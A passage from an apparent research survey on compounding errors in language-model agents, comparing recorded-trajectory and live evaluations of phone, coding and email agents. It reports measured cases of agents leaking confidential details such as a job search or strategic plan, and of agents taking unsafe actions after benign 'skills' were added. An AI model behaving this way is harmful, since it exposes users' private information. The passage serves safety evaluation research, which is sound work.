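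| Change to the assumptions | Runs on track after 69 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The error rate rises steadily to 2.4% | 31% |
| Half the tasks have an error rate of 2%, the other half 0% | 62% |
| A failed run has a 10% chance of recovering at each step | 91% |

The error rate may rise because the history gets longer or because of self-conditioning. In either case the formula is too optimistic.

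If some tasks are harder than others, errors are not independent, because a run with one error is more likely to be on a hard task and so to have more errors. The errors are then concentrated in fewer runs. The formula predicts that only 0.1% of runs will be free of errors after 690 steps, but in the example with two kinds of task the figure is 50%, because errors never occur on the easy tasks.

Recovery makes the largest difference in the table. Miranda suggests modelling a run as a two-state chain, on track or off track, with a chance of leaving or returning at each step. A proof checker could make returning possible by rejecting a bad step and having the model try again. With a 1% chance of leaving and a 10% chance of returning, the share of runs on track settles at $0.10/(0.10+0.01)$, or 91%, and stays there as runs get longer. Miranda proposes comparing this model with LeCun's on real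 success rates at different lengths, but has not yet reported a result.

A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* expects some recovery because a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it. This shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. Recovery after a safety violation cannot lower the episode violation rate.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* also challenges the constant rate, proposing that a few key tokens carry most of the risk and the rest are nearly safe. But if the average error rate stays the same, spreading it unevenly over the tokens can only lower the chance of a correct text. Suppose 10 tokens out of 100 each have a 10% chance of error and the other 90 have none. The average is 1%, and the chance of a correct text is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, compared with 37% for a uniform rate.

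The benefit appears if key tokens become rarer as texts get longer. A 1,000-token text with only 20 key tokens is correct 12% of the time, compared with 0.004% under a uniform 1% error rate. The argument depends on how quickly the number of key tokens grows with text length. For an agent that spends most of its steps reading files, the number of deletions may matter more than the number of steps.

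LeCun's $e$ also depends on what counts as correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead defines success for the whole output, whose distance from the reference must stay within a chosen tolerance. For code, the distance can be the number of failed tests. A model may write a different word from the reference thousands of times without failing a test, so how often it departs from the reference is a poor estimate of $e$.

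### Why He and Arora disagree

He and colleagues measured a difference of less than 3% between reference and model-written prefixes, while Arora and colleagues found 39% excess error with ordinary sampling. Their designs differ in several ways:

| | He and colleagues (EB-C) | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Error ratio at one position | Total excess error up to a position |
| Decoding | Sampling from the full probabilities | Greedy, beam search and several kinds of sampling |
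| Reference model | Generated the tested model's training data | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia |
| Tested model | Trained on the reference model's text | GPT-2 without that fine-tuning |
| Loss | Total variation or Jensen–Shannon, both bounded | Log ratio, unbounded |
| Longest text | 100 tokens | 512 tokens |

Decoding does not explain the 39%, because that figure comes from the same kind of sampling that He and colleagues used.

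Accounting for the different quantities measured makes the disagreement larger, because Arora and colleagues' total includes the early positions, where there is hardly any excess. If the excess at each position rises linearly from zero, the excess at the last position is twice the cumulative figure. A cumulative 39% at 512 tokens would then mean an excess of about 15% at the 100th token, whereas He and colleagues found less than 3% at every length they tried. Shorter texts therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

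The choice of loss could explain some of the rest. Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 1% and the tested model gives it one in a million. That word adds about 0.09 nats to the log-ratio loss but at most 0.01 to total variation. If a model's own text leads to a few more predictions like this, the log ratio can rise sharply while total variation barely changes. Total variation measures how much probability is on the wrong words, while the log ratio gives extra weight to words the model almost rules out.

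The reference is probably the most important difference. Arora and colleagues report GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia as "zero-shot", meaning without training on that collection, so some of the 39% may come from unfamiliar text rather than accumulated errors. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on text sampled from the oracle and repeating their measurement would show how much of the 39% remains.

Other early measurements are inconclusive. Arora and colleagues cite two 2019 papers that found evidence of exposure bias, but He and colleagues objected to both. One paper compared a model's performance on training data with its performance on new data, which measures how well the model generalizes regardless of which prefixes it receives. The other counted how often a proposed model gave the correct word a higher probability than a baseline did, and He and colleagues saw no clear connection between that count and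 exposure bias.

### Unfamiliar inputs and hallucination

Research on machine translation also suggests that unfamiliar inputs matter. Wang and Sennrich (2020) linked exposure bias to hallucination under domain shift, where the source text differs in kind from the training data, such as medical text for a system trained on legal documents. In translation, a hallucination is typically fluent output that has little to do with the source sentence.

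The connection is plausible because a system that gets little help from an unfamiliar source may rely more on the words it has already written, including any wrong ones. The training objective's guarantee would not prevent this, since it applies only to source texts like those in training.

But domain shift can cause bad translations without exposure bias, because the system may choose the wrong words even after a correct partial translation. Arora and colleagues called the evidence weak because Wang and Sennrich neither analyzed exposure bias formally nor linked it directly to the worse performance. A direct test would keep the unfamiliar source sentence fixed, give the system either a correct partial translation or its own, and judge only the words that follow. The same distinction matters for agents because a new kind of task may raise the violation rate after a reference history as well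 as after the agent's own.

### Newer measurements of growth with length

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so errors have more room to build up than in He and colleagues' 100-token prefixes. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small student model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on reasoning written by a larger teacher, either Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-120b. They then compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own reasoning with its probabilities after the teacher's reasoning. The divergence generally grew as the reasoning got longer, which they attribute to accumulating errors.

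Another explanation is that the two texts become less alike as they get longer. Two correct solutions to the same problem may start with the same equation but be at different stages 1,000 tokens later, so even a perfect model would make different predictions after each. Wang and colleagues compared the teacher's probabilities after the same two kinds of text and found that its predictions also diverged more with length. Comparing two independent solutions by the same teacher would show how much divergence to expect without any drift by the student.

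They also found that the student was more confident than the teacher in the tokens the student had written. With ordinary sampling, this has to be true on average for any two models whose probabilities differ, because a model's own distribution gives its samples a higher average log probability than any other distribution does. This finding therefore does not show that the student's tokens were wrong.

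*MemDLM* (2026) extends the comparison to masked diffusion language models. These start with a response in which every word is masked and fill in the words over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The experiment gives the model a partly filled response and measures its loss in predicting the reference response. In the static condition, the visible words come from the reference, and in the sequential condition, the model has filled them in itself. The measure is

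$$\mathcal{R}_{EB}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}}},$$

and for a standard model it rises steeply during generation.

This shows that the mismatch between training and use also affects models that do not write from left to right. But the steep rise probably overstates the harm, because the target is the reference response in both conditions. If the model has started a different and equally good response, the remaining reference words no longer fit, and the model may be right to predict them badly. Ranzato and colleagues illustrated this problem with the sentence about a long walk.

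Errors can also grow faster than length when the model has written none of the prefix. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) measured the error in the probabilities that GPT-2 models gave to test sentences, and compared it with the average error per token times the number of tokens. The actual error was larger, and the difference grew with sentence length. The models only scored these sentences, so their own mistakes could not have caused the excess. Longer sentences may be rarer or harder. Arora and colleagues' measure allows for this by dividing by the error on reference prefixes of the same length, and a safety test needs a similar comparison at each step.

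### What training on the model's own outputs changes

In ordinary distillation, a student learns to predict text that a teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. If this produces a better student, the histories seem a natural explanation, since the student has now trained on its own. But the loss usually changes as well. Wang and colleagues give the two objectives as

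$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_{\text{teacher}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_{\text{student}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)\big],$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. The ordinary loss mainly penalizes a student for missing words the teacher might choose. The on-policy loss mainly penalizes it for choosing words the teacher considers unlikely. The second loss could make a student's output more reliable even on the teacher's histories.

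On-policy distillation also depends on a teacher that gives good guidance after a student's mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that the teacher often cannot do this, because a badly flawed solution is as unfamiliar to the teacher as it is to the student. They call this reversed exposure bias. In their method, MOTAB, the student reasons by itself while the teacher computes how probable each step is. Each step must meet a probability threshold, which is lower where the teacher's own predictions are uncertain. If a step falls below the threshold, MOTAB returns to the point before the sharpest drop in probability, and the teacher writes a correction from there. The training text contains the student's flawed steps, a transition, and the teacher's correction.

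This method improved performance on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average across three student models. The gain may come from practice on the student's own histories, or from the explicit examples of noticing and correcting a mistake in the training text. A developer using this method to train an agent would have to exclude the unsafe action from the loss, or the agent would learn the action along with the correction.

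Li and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for agents. They trained Qwen3 students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to fix software bugs, with Qwen3-Coder-30B as the teacher. In their DAgger-style method, student and teacher take turns at random within a run, and the student learns to copy what the teacher would have done at every step, whoever actually acted. In a variant based on AggreVaTe, an older imitation-learning method, the student takes the first part of the run and the teacher finishes it. Li and colleagues tested the results on 466 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified:

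| Training | Histories come from | Solved, 4B | Solved, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | Student, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | Random mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The three methods that use student histories scored higher than supervised fine-tuning at both model sizes, but some of the differences are small. With 466 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is almost 3 points if the results are independent. The half-point gain from on-policy distillation in the 4B model could easily be due to chance, but the 6.4-point gain from the DAgger-style method in the 8B model probably is not.

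The training data differed in other ways besides the histories. For supervised fine-tuning, the teacher attempted each of the 2,338 training tasks once, and Li and colleagues kept the 684 runs that passed the tests, so that student saw only tasks the teacher had solved. The other three methods collected 512 runs in each of five rounds and kept every run that submitted a valid solution, right or wrong, so they could learn from more runs and harder tasks. The learning rates also differed.

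Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the methods at equal numbers of training samples, using the 4B model and 100 of the test tasks. With the most samples, the DAgger-style student solved 26 tasks and the one trained by supervised fine-tuning solved 19. This makes the amount of data a less likely explanation, but the seven-task difference is only slightly more than one standard error, and the methods still differed in filtering.

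The gains probably didn't come mainly from matching the agent's own histories, because the method with more student-written histories did worse. In the DAgger-style method, the teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. Even in those last rounds, the student would take all of the first ten turns in only about one run in 10,000. In the AggreVaTe-style variant, the student took up to 40 turns in a row before the teacher stepped in. Both methods used the same teacher labels, loss and number of runs, but the variant's task success rate was 2.5 to 2.8 points lower.

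Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak student's early runs, which often get stuck, so the teacher advises on histories from which little progress is possible. At about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger-style student solved 20 of the 100 tasks, compared with 13 for on-policy distillation. This suggests that useful training histories need some of the student's mistakes but also enough progress to make the teacher's next action worth copying. On-policy distillation also used a different loss, so the histories may not be the only reason it solved fewer tasks.

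To test whether covariate shift fell, Li and colleagues measured the divergence between student and teacher on histories from the student's runs. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10. This is evidence that the DAgger-style student stays closer to its teacher when it runs freely. But they did not report the same divergence on the teacher's histories, so the gap can't be calculated. If that divergence also rose under supervised fine-tuning, overfitting could explain the increase.

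A cleaner experiment would train two students on equal numbers of steps from the same tasks, using the same loss, the same filtering and the teacher's actions as targets. One student would train only on the teacher's histories and the other only on histories from student runs. Testing both students on both kinds of history would show whether training on student histories reduces the difference between the two scores or simply improves both.

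## Recorded-trajectory tests and live tests of agents

A live test of an agent needs a working environment, a way to reset it after each run, and a check on the outcome. A test on recorded runs needs only the recordings, so it takes fewer resources and is easier to repeat. Researchers who build agents for phone apps have run both kinds of test on the same models. They measured task success rather than safety, but their results show several ways the two scores can differ.

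### One recorded path

A phone agent receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as tapping a point on the screen, scrolling or typing. AndroidControl is a collection of recorded tasks in Android apps, averaging 5.5 steps each. In the usual test, the model receives the recorded history up to some step, and its next action counts as correct if it matches the recorded one. AndroidWorld is a live test of 116 tasks, in which the agent operates the apps itself.

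*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on both tests for several models. AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched 69.2% of the recorded steps and UI-S1-7B matched 68.2%. In the live test, AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed 16.4% of the tasks and UI-S1-7B completed 34.0%.

A score on recorded runs can be too high because the tester undoes every mistake. If the agent taps the wrong button at step two, it still gets the right screen at step three. In a live run, it would be on the wrong screen and have to find its way back.

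Some of the difference, though, arises because one score is per step and the other is per task. If an agent matched 69% of steps and its mismatches were independent, it would match every step of a 5.5-step task only $0.69^{5.5}$, or 13%, of the time. A tester who compares the two scores will therefore find a large gap even if the agent behaves identically on both kinds of history.

The recorded score can also be too low. An agent can often reach the same phone setting through a menu or a search box, but the recording contains only one of these routes.

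Recorded runs do give a lower limit on live success. Let $m_t$ be the share of recorded histories at step $t$ after which the agent's action differs from the recorded one. As with the per-step errors in imitation learning, the chance of any departure in $T$ steps is at most the sum of these shares. If the environment always responds as it did in the recording, and the recorded run succeeds, then

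$$\text{live success}\;\ge\;1-\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t.$$

With five steps and a mismatch rate of 2% at each, at least 90% of live runs must succeed. At a mismatch rate of 31%, this lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. There is no matching upper bound, because an agent that leaves the recorded path may still succeed, and the recording doesn't show what happens on other paths.

The bound also assumes that if an agent has matched every recorded action so far, its history is the same as the recording's. This is false for most agents, because their history also includes the reasoning they write out.

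### The agent's own words in the history

Lu and colleagues point out that the agent receives different material in the two tests. In a shorter notation than theirs, the histories at step $t$ are

$$h_t^{\mathrm{rec}}=\big[s_i^{\mathrm{rec}},\,a_i^{\mathrm{rec}}\big]_{i<t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_t^{\mathrm{live}}=\big[s_i,\,r_i,\,a_i\big]_{i<t}.$$

For each earlier step $i$, $s_i$ is the screenshot, $r_i$ is the agent's reasoning, and $a_i$ is its action. The label "rec" marks items from the recording. The recorded history has no reasoning, so the two histories differ even if every action is the same.

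Their Semi-Online Performance test (SOP) removes this difference while still using only recordings:

1. The agent sees the first recorded screenshot and writes its reasoning and an action.
2. If the action matches the recorded one, the agent's own reasoning and action go into the history, and the next recorded screenshot appears.
3. At the first mismatch, the test of that task ends.

SOP produces two figures: progress, which is the average share of a task that the agent completes before the test ends, and the share of tasks it completes in full. These are the nine models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for which Lu and colleagues give all the scores:

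| Model | Recorded steps matched | SOP progress | SOP tasks completed | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.8% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen with supervised fine-tuning | 56.1% | 17.0% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen with offline reinforcement learning | 59.0% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
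| Qwen with semi-online reinforcement learning | 66.8% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 30.4% |
| UI-S1-7B (fine-tuned, then semi-online) | 68.2% | 32.4% | 16.3% | 34.0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2% | 17.1% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5% | 28.1% | 14.0% | 33.0% |

SOP separates AgentCPM-GUI-8B from UI-S1-7B, which the ordinary recorded score does not. Lu and colleagues report that SOP predicts AndroidWorld scores with an $R^2$ of 0.934, against 0.470 for the ordinary score on AndroidControl and 0.398 for the one on GUI Odyssey, another set of recordings. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one score that a fitted line or curve accounts for.)

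The size of SOP's advantage depends on which models are included in the fit. For the nine models in the table, a linear fit of the live score on the average of the two SOP figures gives an $R^2$ of about 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary recorded score. SOP still predicts live success better, but the fit is not close to perfect. With 116 live tasks, each live score also has a standard error of about 4 points.

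SOP may fit live success better because it scores runs of consecutive steps instead of single steps, rather than because it puts the agent's own words in the history. Live success also depends on getting many steps right in a row. To separate the two explanations, a tester could keep the recorded histories and count how many tasks have every step right. If that score predicted live success as well as SOP does, the source of the history would matter little to the fit.

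SOP also cannot measure the effects of mistakes, because it stops at the first one. In the disk-space task, it would stop as soon as the agent made a bare listing instead of a detailed one, so the score would not count any bad deletion that might have followed.

### Training on the same kind of history

The same paper comes close to isolating the effect of training a model on its own history rather than a given one. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two ways on the same recordings. Offline training always gave the model the recorded history, while semi-online training gave it its own reasoning and actions. Both methods led the model to match more of the recorded steps, but live success rose from 14.9% to only 15.7% with offline training and to 30.4% with semi-online training.

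The semi-online version used a different reward, which also gave each step credit for the steps that followed it. Setting this credit to zero produced the worst results of the values tested. The doubling in live success therefore has at least two possible causes.

The paper also includes a smaller comparison that is relevant to rewritten demonstrations. When a model departs from the recording during semi-online training, the method can substitute the recorded action so that the model can continue with the rest of the task. Lu and colleagues tested three ways to supply the reasoning for the substituted action. With 1,000 training samples and no limit on replacements, the live success rate was 34.5% with no reasoning, 32.8% with reasoning that the model in training wrote after a hint, and 24.0% with reasoning written by a separate model. Without any replacements, the rate was 30.0%.

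Using another model's reasoning seems to have done more harm than leaving the reasoning out, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the difference in style between the two models. The sample of live tasks is small, but the result was similar when they made only one or two replacements. When a separate model rewrites an unsafe run, it usually rewrites the reasoning too, so an agent trained on such runs may learn to act safely after a kind of reasoning it never produces itself.

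### Falling back to the recording

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, handle mismatches differently. For each earlier step in their semi-online evaluation (SOEval), the history contains the agent's own action and reasoning if that action matched the recording exactly, and the recorded action otherwise. After a mismatch, the test continues to the end of the task.

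Suppose a recorded task has five steps, and the agent matches all of them except step three:

| Test | Source of the history at step four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recorded test | Recording | 4 of 5 steps |
| SOP | Not reached | Progress of 2 out of 5 steps |
| SOEval | Agent for steps one and two, recording for step three | 4 of 5 steps |
| Live test | Agent for all three steps | Success or failure of the whole task |

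SOEval makes fuller use of each recording, but like the ordinary test, it doesn't show what the agent would do after making its own mistake at step three.

Across the model families that Qu and colleagues tested, scores were higher with SOEval than with purely recorded histories. Models were more accurate after their own text than after text from another source, which is the opposite of what exposure bias predicts. This may be partly because reasoning records useful facts, such as what the agent has already checked. Comparing recorded histories that lack reasoning with live histories that include it would measure this benefit together with any harm from mistakes, and the two could cancel out.

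Qu and colleagues also compared SOEval with live AndroidWorld scores for six models and found that SOEval correlated more strongly with the live scores than the ordinary test did. They fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters to those six points, so a close fit is not very surprising. They treat SOEval as a single-step approximation, not a replacement for live tests.

### Measuring how far the histories drift

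Phone agents' scores show that the source of the history can matter, but they don't measure how different the histories are. Lauffer and colleagues measured that difference for software-repair agents, in the study where an expert took over a failed search for a bug after 29 turns. They used an embedding model to turn each history into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. At each turn, they computed the Fréchet distance between the student's embedded histories and the expert's.

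In its usual form for embeddings, this distance summarizes each set of histories by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the set spreads out. The squared distance is

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

If each history were a single number, the squared distance would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two sets with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 5 would be $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ apart. The distance grows if the student's typical history differs from the expert's, or if the student's histories are much more varied.

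The distance fell until about turn 10 and then rose. The early fall may occur because agents start exploring a codebase in different ways but soon open the same few files. The later rise is consistent with compounding errors. But runs end at different times, so a comparison at a late turn includes only the runs still going. If the student's unfinished runs involve different bugs from the expert's, the distance can rise even without errors.

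Embedding distance is also a poor measure of danger. A command that deletes a browser cache and one that deletes a photo folder may differ by a single word and have similar embeddings, while the embeddings of two harmless commands for listing a disk may be much further apart. A tester can use the distance to find the turns at which the recordings stop resembling the agent's own runs, but still has to score the actions there.

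Lauffer and colleagues then changed the training data. The student starts a run, the expert takes over partway through and finishes it, and the run goes into the training set if it passes the task's tests. Like DAgger, this shows the student what an expert does in situations the student created. On SWE-bench Verified, the method achieved relative gains over ordinary imitation of expert runs of 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. A relative gain of 14% would take a student from fixing 20% of bugs to fixing 22.8%. Li and colleagues' AggreVaTe-style method switches in the same way, and its relative gains were 7% and 17%.

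### One final message after a prepared run

Task success cannot replace a safety score. In *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), six agents handled a user's emails, calendars and notes, and between 86% and 92% of their privacy leaks happened on tasks they completed. An agent that gets further in a live run also has more chances to send something it should not.

The most direct comparison between the two kinds of safety test comes from privacy research, where researchers turned a benchmark of recorded runs into a live one. The original benchmark, *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li et al., 2024), builds on contextual integrity, the theory that whether sharing information is right depends on who shares what, about whom, with whom and under what conditions. In one case, an agent helps John write an email to his manager. John's calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about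 a new job, which the agent should not reveal to the manager.

Shao and colleagues collected 493 such situations from privacy laws, research on vulnerable groups and crowdworkers. They built each test case as follows:

1. GPT-4 expands the situation into a short story and writes a user instruction that does not mention what to keep private.
2. An agent carries out the instruction in a simulated environment, where GPT-4 invents the results of each tool call so that they include the sensitive information.
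3. The researchers remove the agent's final action, such as sending the email.
4. The model under test receives everything before that point and writes the final action itself.

A case counts as a leak if a reader could infer any of the listed sensitive facts from the final action. When prompted to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked in 25.7% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.7%.

This leak rate is a teacher-forced step violation rate, measured only at the last step. The history's author chose the tool results to tempt the agent, so the history is not a model of good conduct. The sensitive fact is already in the agent's input when the test starts. A live agent might never open the calendar, and then it could not leak the entry, which would make the live rate lower than the recorded one.

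Having a model write an action is still a much better test than asking it a question. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated the PrivacyLens tests and found that a model recognized the information as private 98.0% of the time but leaked it in 33.1% of cases. In its reasoning before the leaks, the model rarely mentioned privacy and dealt only with finishing the task.

### The same cases with live tools

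Wang and colleagues then converted the 150 PrivacyLens cases that use Gmail and Notion, a note-taking app, into live tests. They used GPT-4o to extract the emails and notes from each recorded run, checked them by hand, and loaded them into a test account before each live run. The agent had to find the information itself with working tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. In another live version, a second agent acting for the other person made the request.

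All these results are for OpenAI's o3 model. PrivacyChecker is a set of instructions that makes the model list each piece of information it is about to share, with its sender and recipient, and judge whether to share it. The results below are for the version that puts these instructions in the Gmail tool:

| Test | Leak rate, baseline | Leak rate with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Final action after a recorded run | 17.4% | 7.3% |
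| Live tools | 26.3% | 8.7% |
| Live tools and a second agent | 24.3% | 6.7% |

The baseline agent leaked about one and a half times as often with live tools as after a recorded run, a gap of 8.9 percentage points. If the two sets of 150 results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 4.7 points, so the gap is a little under two standard errors. Because both tests use the same cases, a case-by-case comparison could be more precise, but Wang and colleagues give only the overall rates. The two-agent version had a gap of 6.9 points. In a further 36 cases with three tools each, the leak rate was also higher live (28.6%) than recorded (22.6%), but this sample is far too small to be conclusive on its own.

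With PrivacyChecker, the gap was 1.4 points with live tools and −0.6 points with a second agent. Each percentage point is only one or two of the 150 cases. Still, an agent that checks what it is about to send may depend less on its earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher live rate to noisier runs. In their main example, Emily, who works at another company, proposes a collaboration, and John asks his agent to reply using his emails and notes. These contain a public presentation on industry trends and a confidential strategic plan. In the recorded run, the agent found the relevant material with a few successful tool calls. In the live runs, some calls failed or repeated earlier ones, and the agent sometimes found the confidential plan but not the public presentation. It then wrote the reply from what it had found.

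The poor search would then be like the bare folder listing in the disk-space task, harmless in itself but likely to lead to a violation.

But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Wang and colleagues took it from individual cases in which the agent was safe after the recorded run and leaked in the live one. Such cases would occur even if the agent leaked equally often in both tests. An agent with a 20% chance of leaking in each test would be safe in the first and leak in the second in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, or 24 out of 150.

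They also gave the agent a simpler tool that returned all messages at once. They report cleaner runs and fewer privacy problems, which supports their explanation, but they give no leak rate for this version. The simpler tool also changes what the agent finds, as well as how many calls fail. A more direct test would be to delete only the failed and repeated calls from the noisy live histories and have the model write the final email again. If the model then leaked less often, the noise itself would be a cause. Otherwise, the missing public presentation would be a better explanation.

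The plain leak rate may also understate the live risk, because a live agent that fails before sending an email cannot leak anything, but its run still counts as one of the 150. Wang and colleagues also calculate a leak rate among only the helpful responses for their recorded tests, but they do not report one for the live tests, where agents are more likely to fail to finish.

### Differences that come from the set-up

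Switching from recorded to live testing usually changes more than the history. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, a live privacy benchmark with 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. In their first run of each task, Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 32.5% of tasks with Claude Code and in 43.6% with OpenClaw. This 11-point difference is larger than the gap Wang and colleagues found between recorded and live tests. If a recorded test presents the history in one format and the live agent runs in another, the difference in format alone could produce a gap.

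Results also vary by chance from run to run. Guo and colleagues ran every task five times. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked in 49.4% of tasks in the first run, but in 68.7% of tasks in at least one of the five runs. Across the 12 combinations, this increase ranged from about 4 to 19 percentage points. If evaluators run each case only once in each form, many cases will therefore be safe in one form and unsafe in the other for reasons unrelated to the history.

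Scoring errors can also differ between recorded-trajectory and live tests. Staab and colleagues ran an agent with their PrivacyFlow defence, which plans what to share before acting, on all 493 PrivacyLens cases. The automatic judge flagged 91 privacy failures, but when the researchers checked these, they attributed only 47 to the agent. Of the other 44, nine were too ambiguous to decide and the rest were errors in the test cases or by the judge. The check raised the share of actions without a leak from about 82% to about 90%. If only one form of a test had an 8-point error, that error would be nearly as large as the whole gap between PrivacyLens and its live version.

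### Longer runs

Guo and colleagues found little sign that leaks become more common as runs get longer, as they might if an agent's own history made it less safe. For each combination of model and framework, they sorted the tasks by run length and divided them into five equal groups. For most combinations, the average share of protected facts that leaked changed by less than 5% between the shortest and longest groups. They conclude that leaks depend more on how an agent decides what to share than on any decline over a long run.

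This doesn't contradict the higher leak rate with live tools. Guo and colleagues had no recorded version for comparison, and a run can be long without being noisy. The short and long runs also came from different tasks. A long run may involve more searching but a simpler decision about what to send, and the two effects could offset each other. Guo and colleagues also excluded tasks, short or long, on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenClaw, had not leaked in a trial.

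If every step carried its own risk of a leak, the leak rate per run would rise with the number of steps. It hardly does, so the risk is probably concentrated in the few steps that send or publish something. For those steps, a test of the final action may cover most of the danger if the history before it is realistic.

Staab and colleagues tested agents over a longer span. Their live benchmark, PrivacyBench, contains 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, each with four to eight tasks for the same user. New emails, notes and calendar entries arrive between tasks, and the agent has to keep track of who may know what. Without any defence, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked information in 9.6% to 12.4% of tasks at each of the first seven positions in a sequence, and the rate did not rise steadily.

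Even so, only 52.9% of its sequences were free of leaks. Compounding is not needed to explain this. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided a leak in 89.5% of individual tasks, so if leaks were independent, $0.895^6$, or 51%, of its six-task sequences would be free of leaks. For Kimi K2, which avoided leaks in 68.1% of tasks, the same calculation gives 10%, and the actual share was 13.0%. The actual figures are slightly higher, probably because some sequences are harder than others, so leaks cluster in them.

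An agent's mistakes have less chance to spread in PrivacyBench than in real use. New events follow a fixed timeline, whatever the agent has done, and Staab and colleagues designed later tasks not to depend on success in earlier ones. The leak rate at each position also includes sequences with earlier leaks, so it is not quite the step violation rate in free running. But it is evidence that a longer shared history doesn't by itself make an agent leak more per task.

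### Comparing different cases

Staab and colleagues also compared a single-action test with live use, but used different cases for each. After the recorded PrivacyLens runs, their undefended agent completed the task without a leak in 48.5% of cases. In the live sequences, the six undefended models avoided a leak in 68.1% to 89.5% of tasks. The 48.5% includes only cases in which the agent also completed the task, so it is not strictly comparable with the live figures. Taken at face value, the results would suggest that live use is safer, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found.

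The choice of cases can easily explain the reversal. Shao and colleagues designed every PrivacyLens case to tempt the agent at its final action, while the live sequences also include less tempting tasks. Finding out whether the history makes a difference requires running the same cases both as recorded trajectories and live.

Staab and colleagues also group other privacy benchmarks by form. PrivacyAlign, like PrivacyLens, prepares a run and has the model write one final message. CI-Work and AgentDAM let the agent choose its own actions in a live or simulated environment. SPILLage, which runs web agents on real shopping sites, found that the agents revealed unnecessary information through clicks and navigation five times as often as through text. A test of one final message would miss those leaks, even with a perfectly realistic history, because they happen before that message is written.

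A tester with permission to use logs of real conversations can also cut a logged run just before a risky action, give the model the history and sample the next action many times. If the same model produced the logs, the histories have the right mix of good and poor searches, and no one has to build a live environment for the risky step. If an earlier model produced them, the test shows how the new model continues its predecessor's work, much like the takeover tests for goal drift. The method scores only the next action, so it cannot show where that action would have led.

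## Defining the gap for safety violations

The privacy tests with live tools compared leak rates for whole cases, so they can't show at which step a gap arises. The measures from text generation work step by step, but they score words instead of broken rules. No published measure seems to track the gap in broken rules step by step. This section's measure combines published parts: a definition of an unsafe run from agent safety research, an error rate per step from survival statistics, and the comparison of two kinds of history from exposure-bias research. The combination and all the worked examples are new, and nobody has yet tried the measure on an agent.

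### What counts as a violation

A violation is an executed action that breaks a stated rule, and a run is unsafe if it contains at least one. The share of unsafe runs is the same kind of measure as the "unsafe action rate" that Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported for five models in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* They gave the models harmful requests with and without "skills", which are reusable written instructions for ordinary work such as uploading files. In 50 cases, the agent was safe without skills and unsafe with them. In 24 of those unsafe runs, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so a test that checked only whether it did would have missed almost half of the new unsafe runs.

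The tester has to write the rule down first, because the same action can be allowed in one case and forbidden in another. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents at 700 risky moments from recorded phone use. They note that an agent may send a message it has drafted if the user asked it to send one, but not if the user asked only for a draft.

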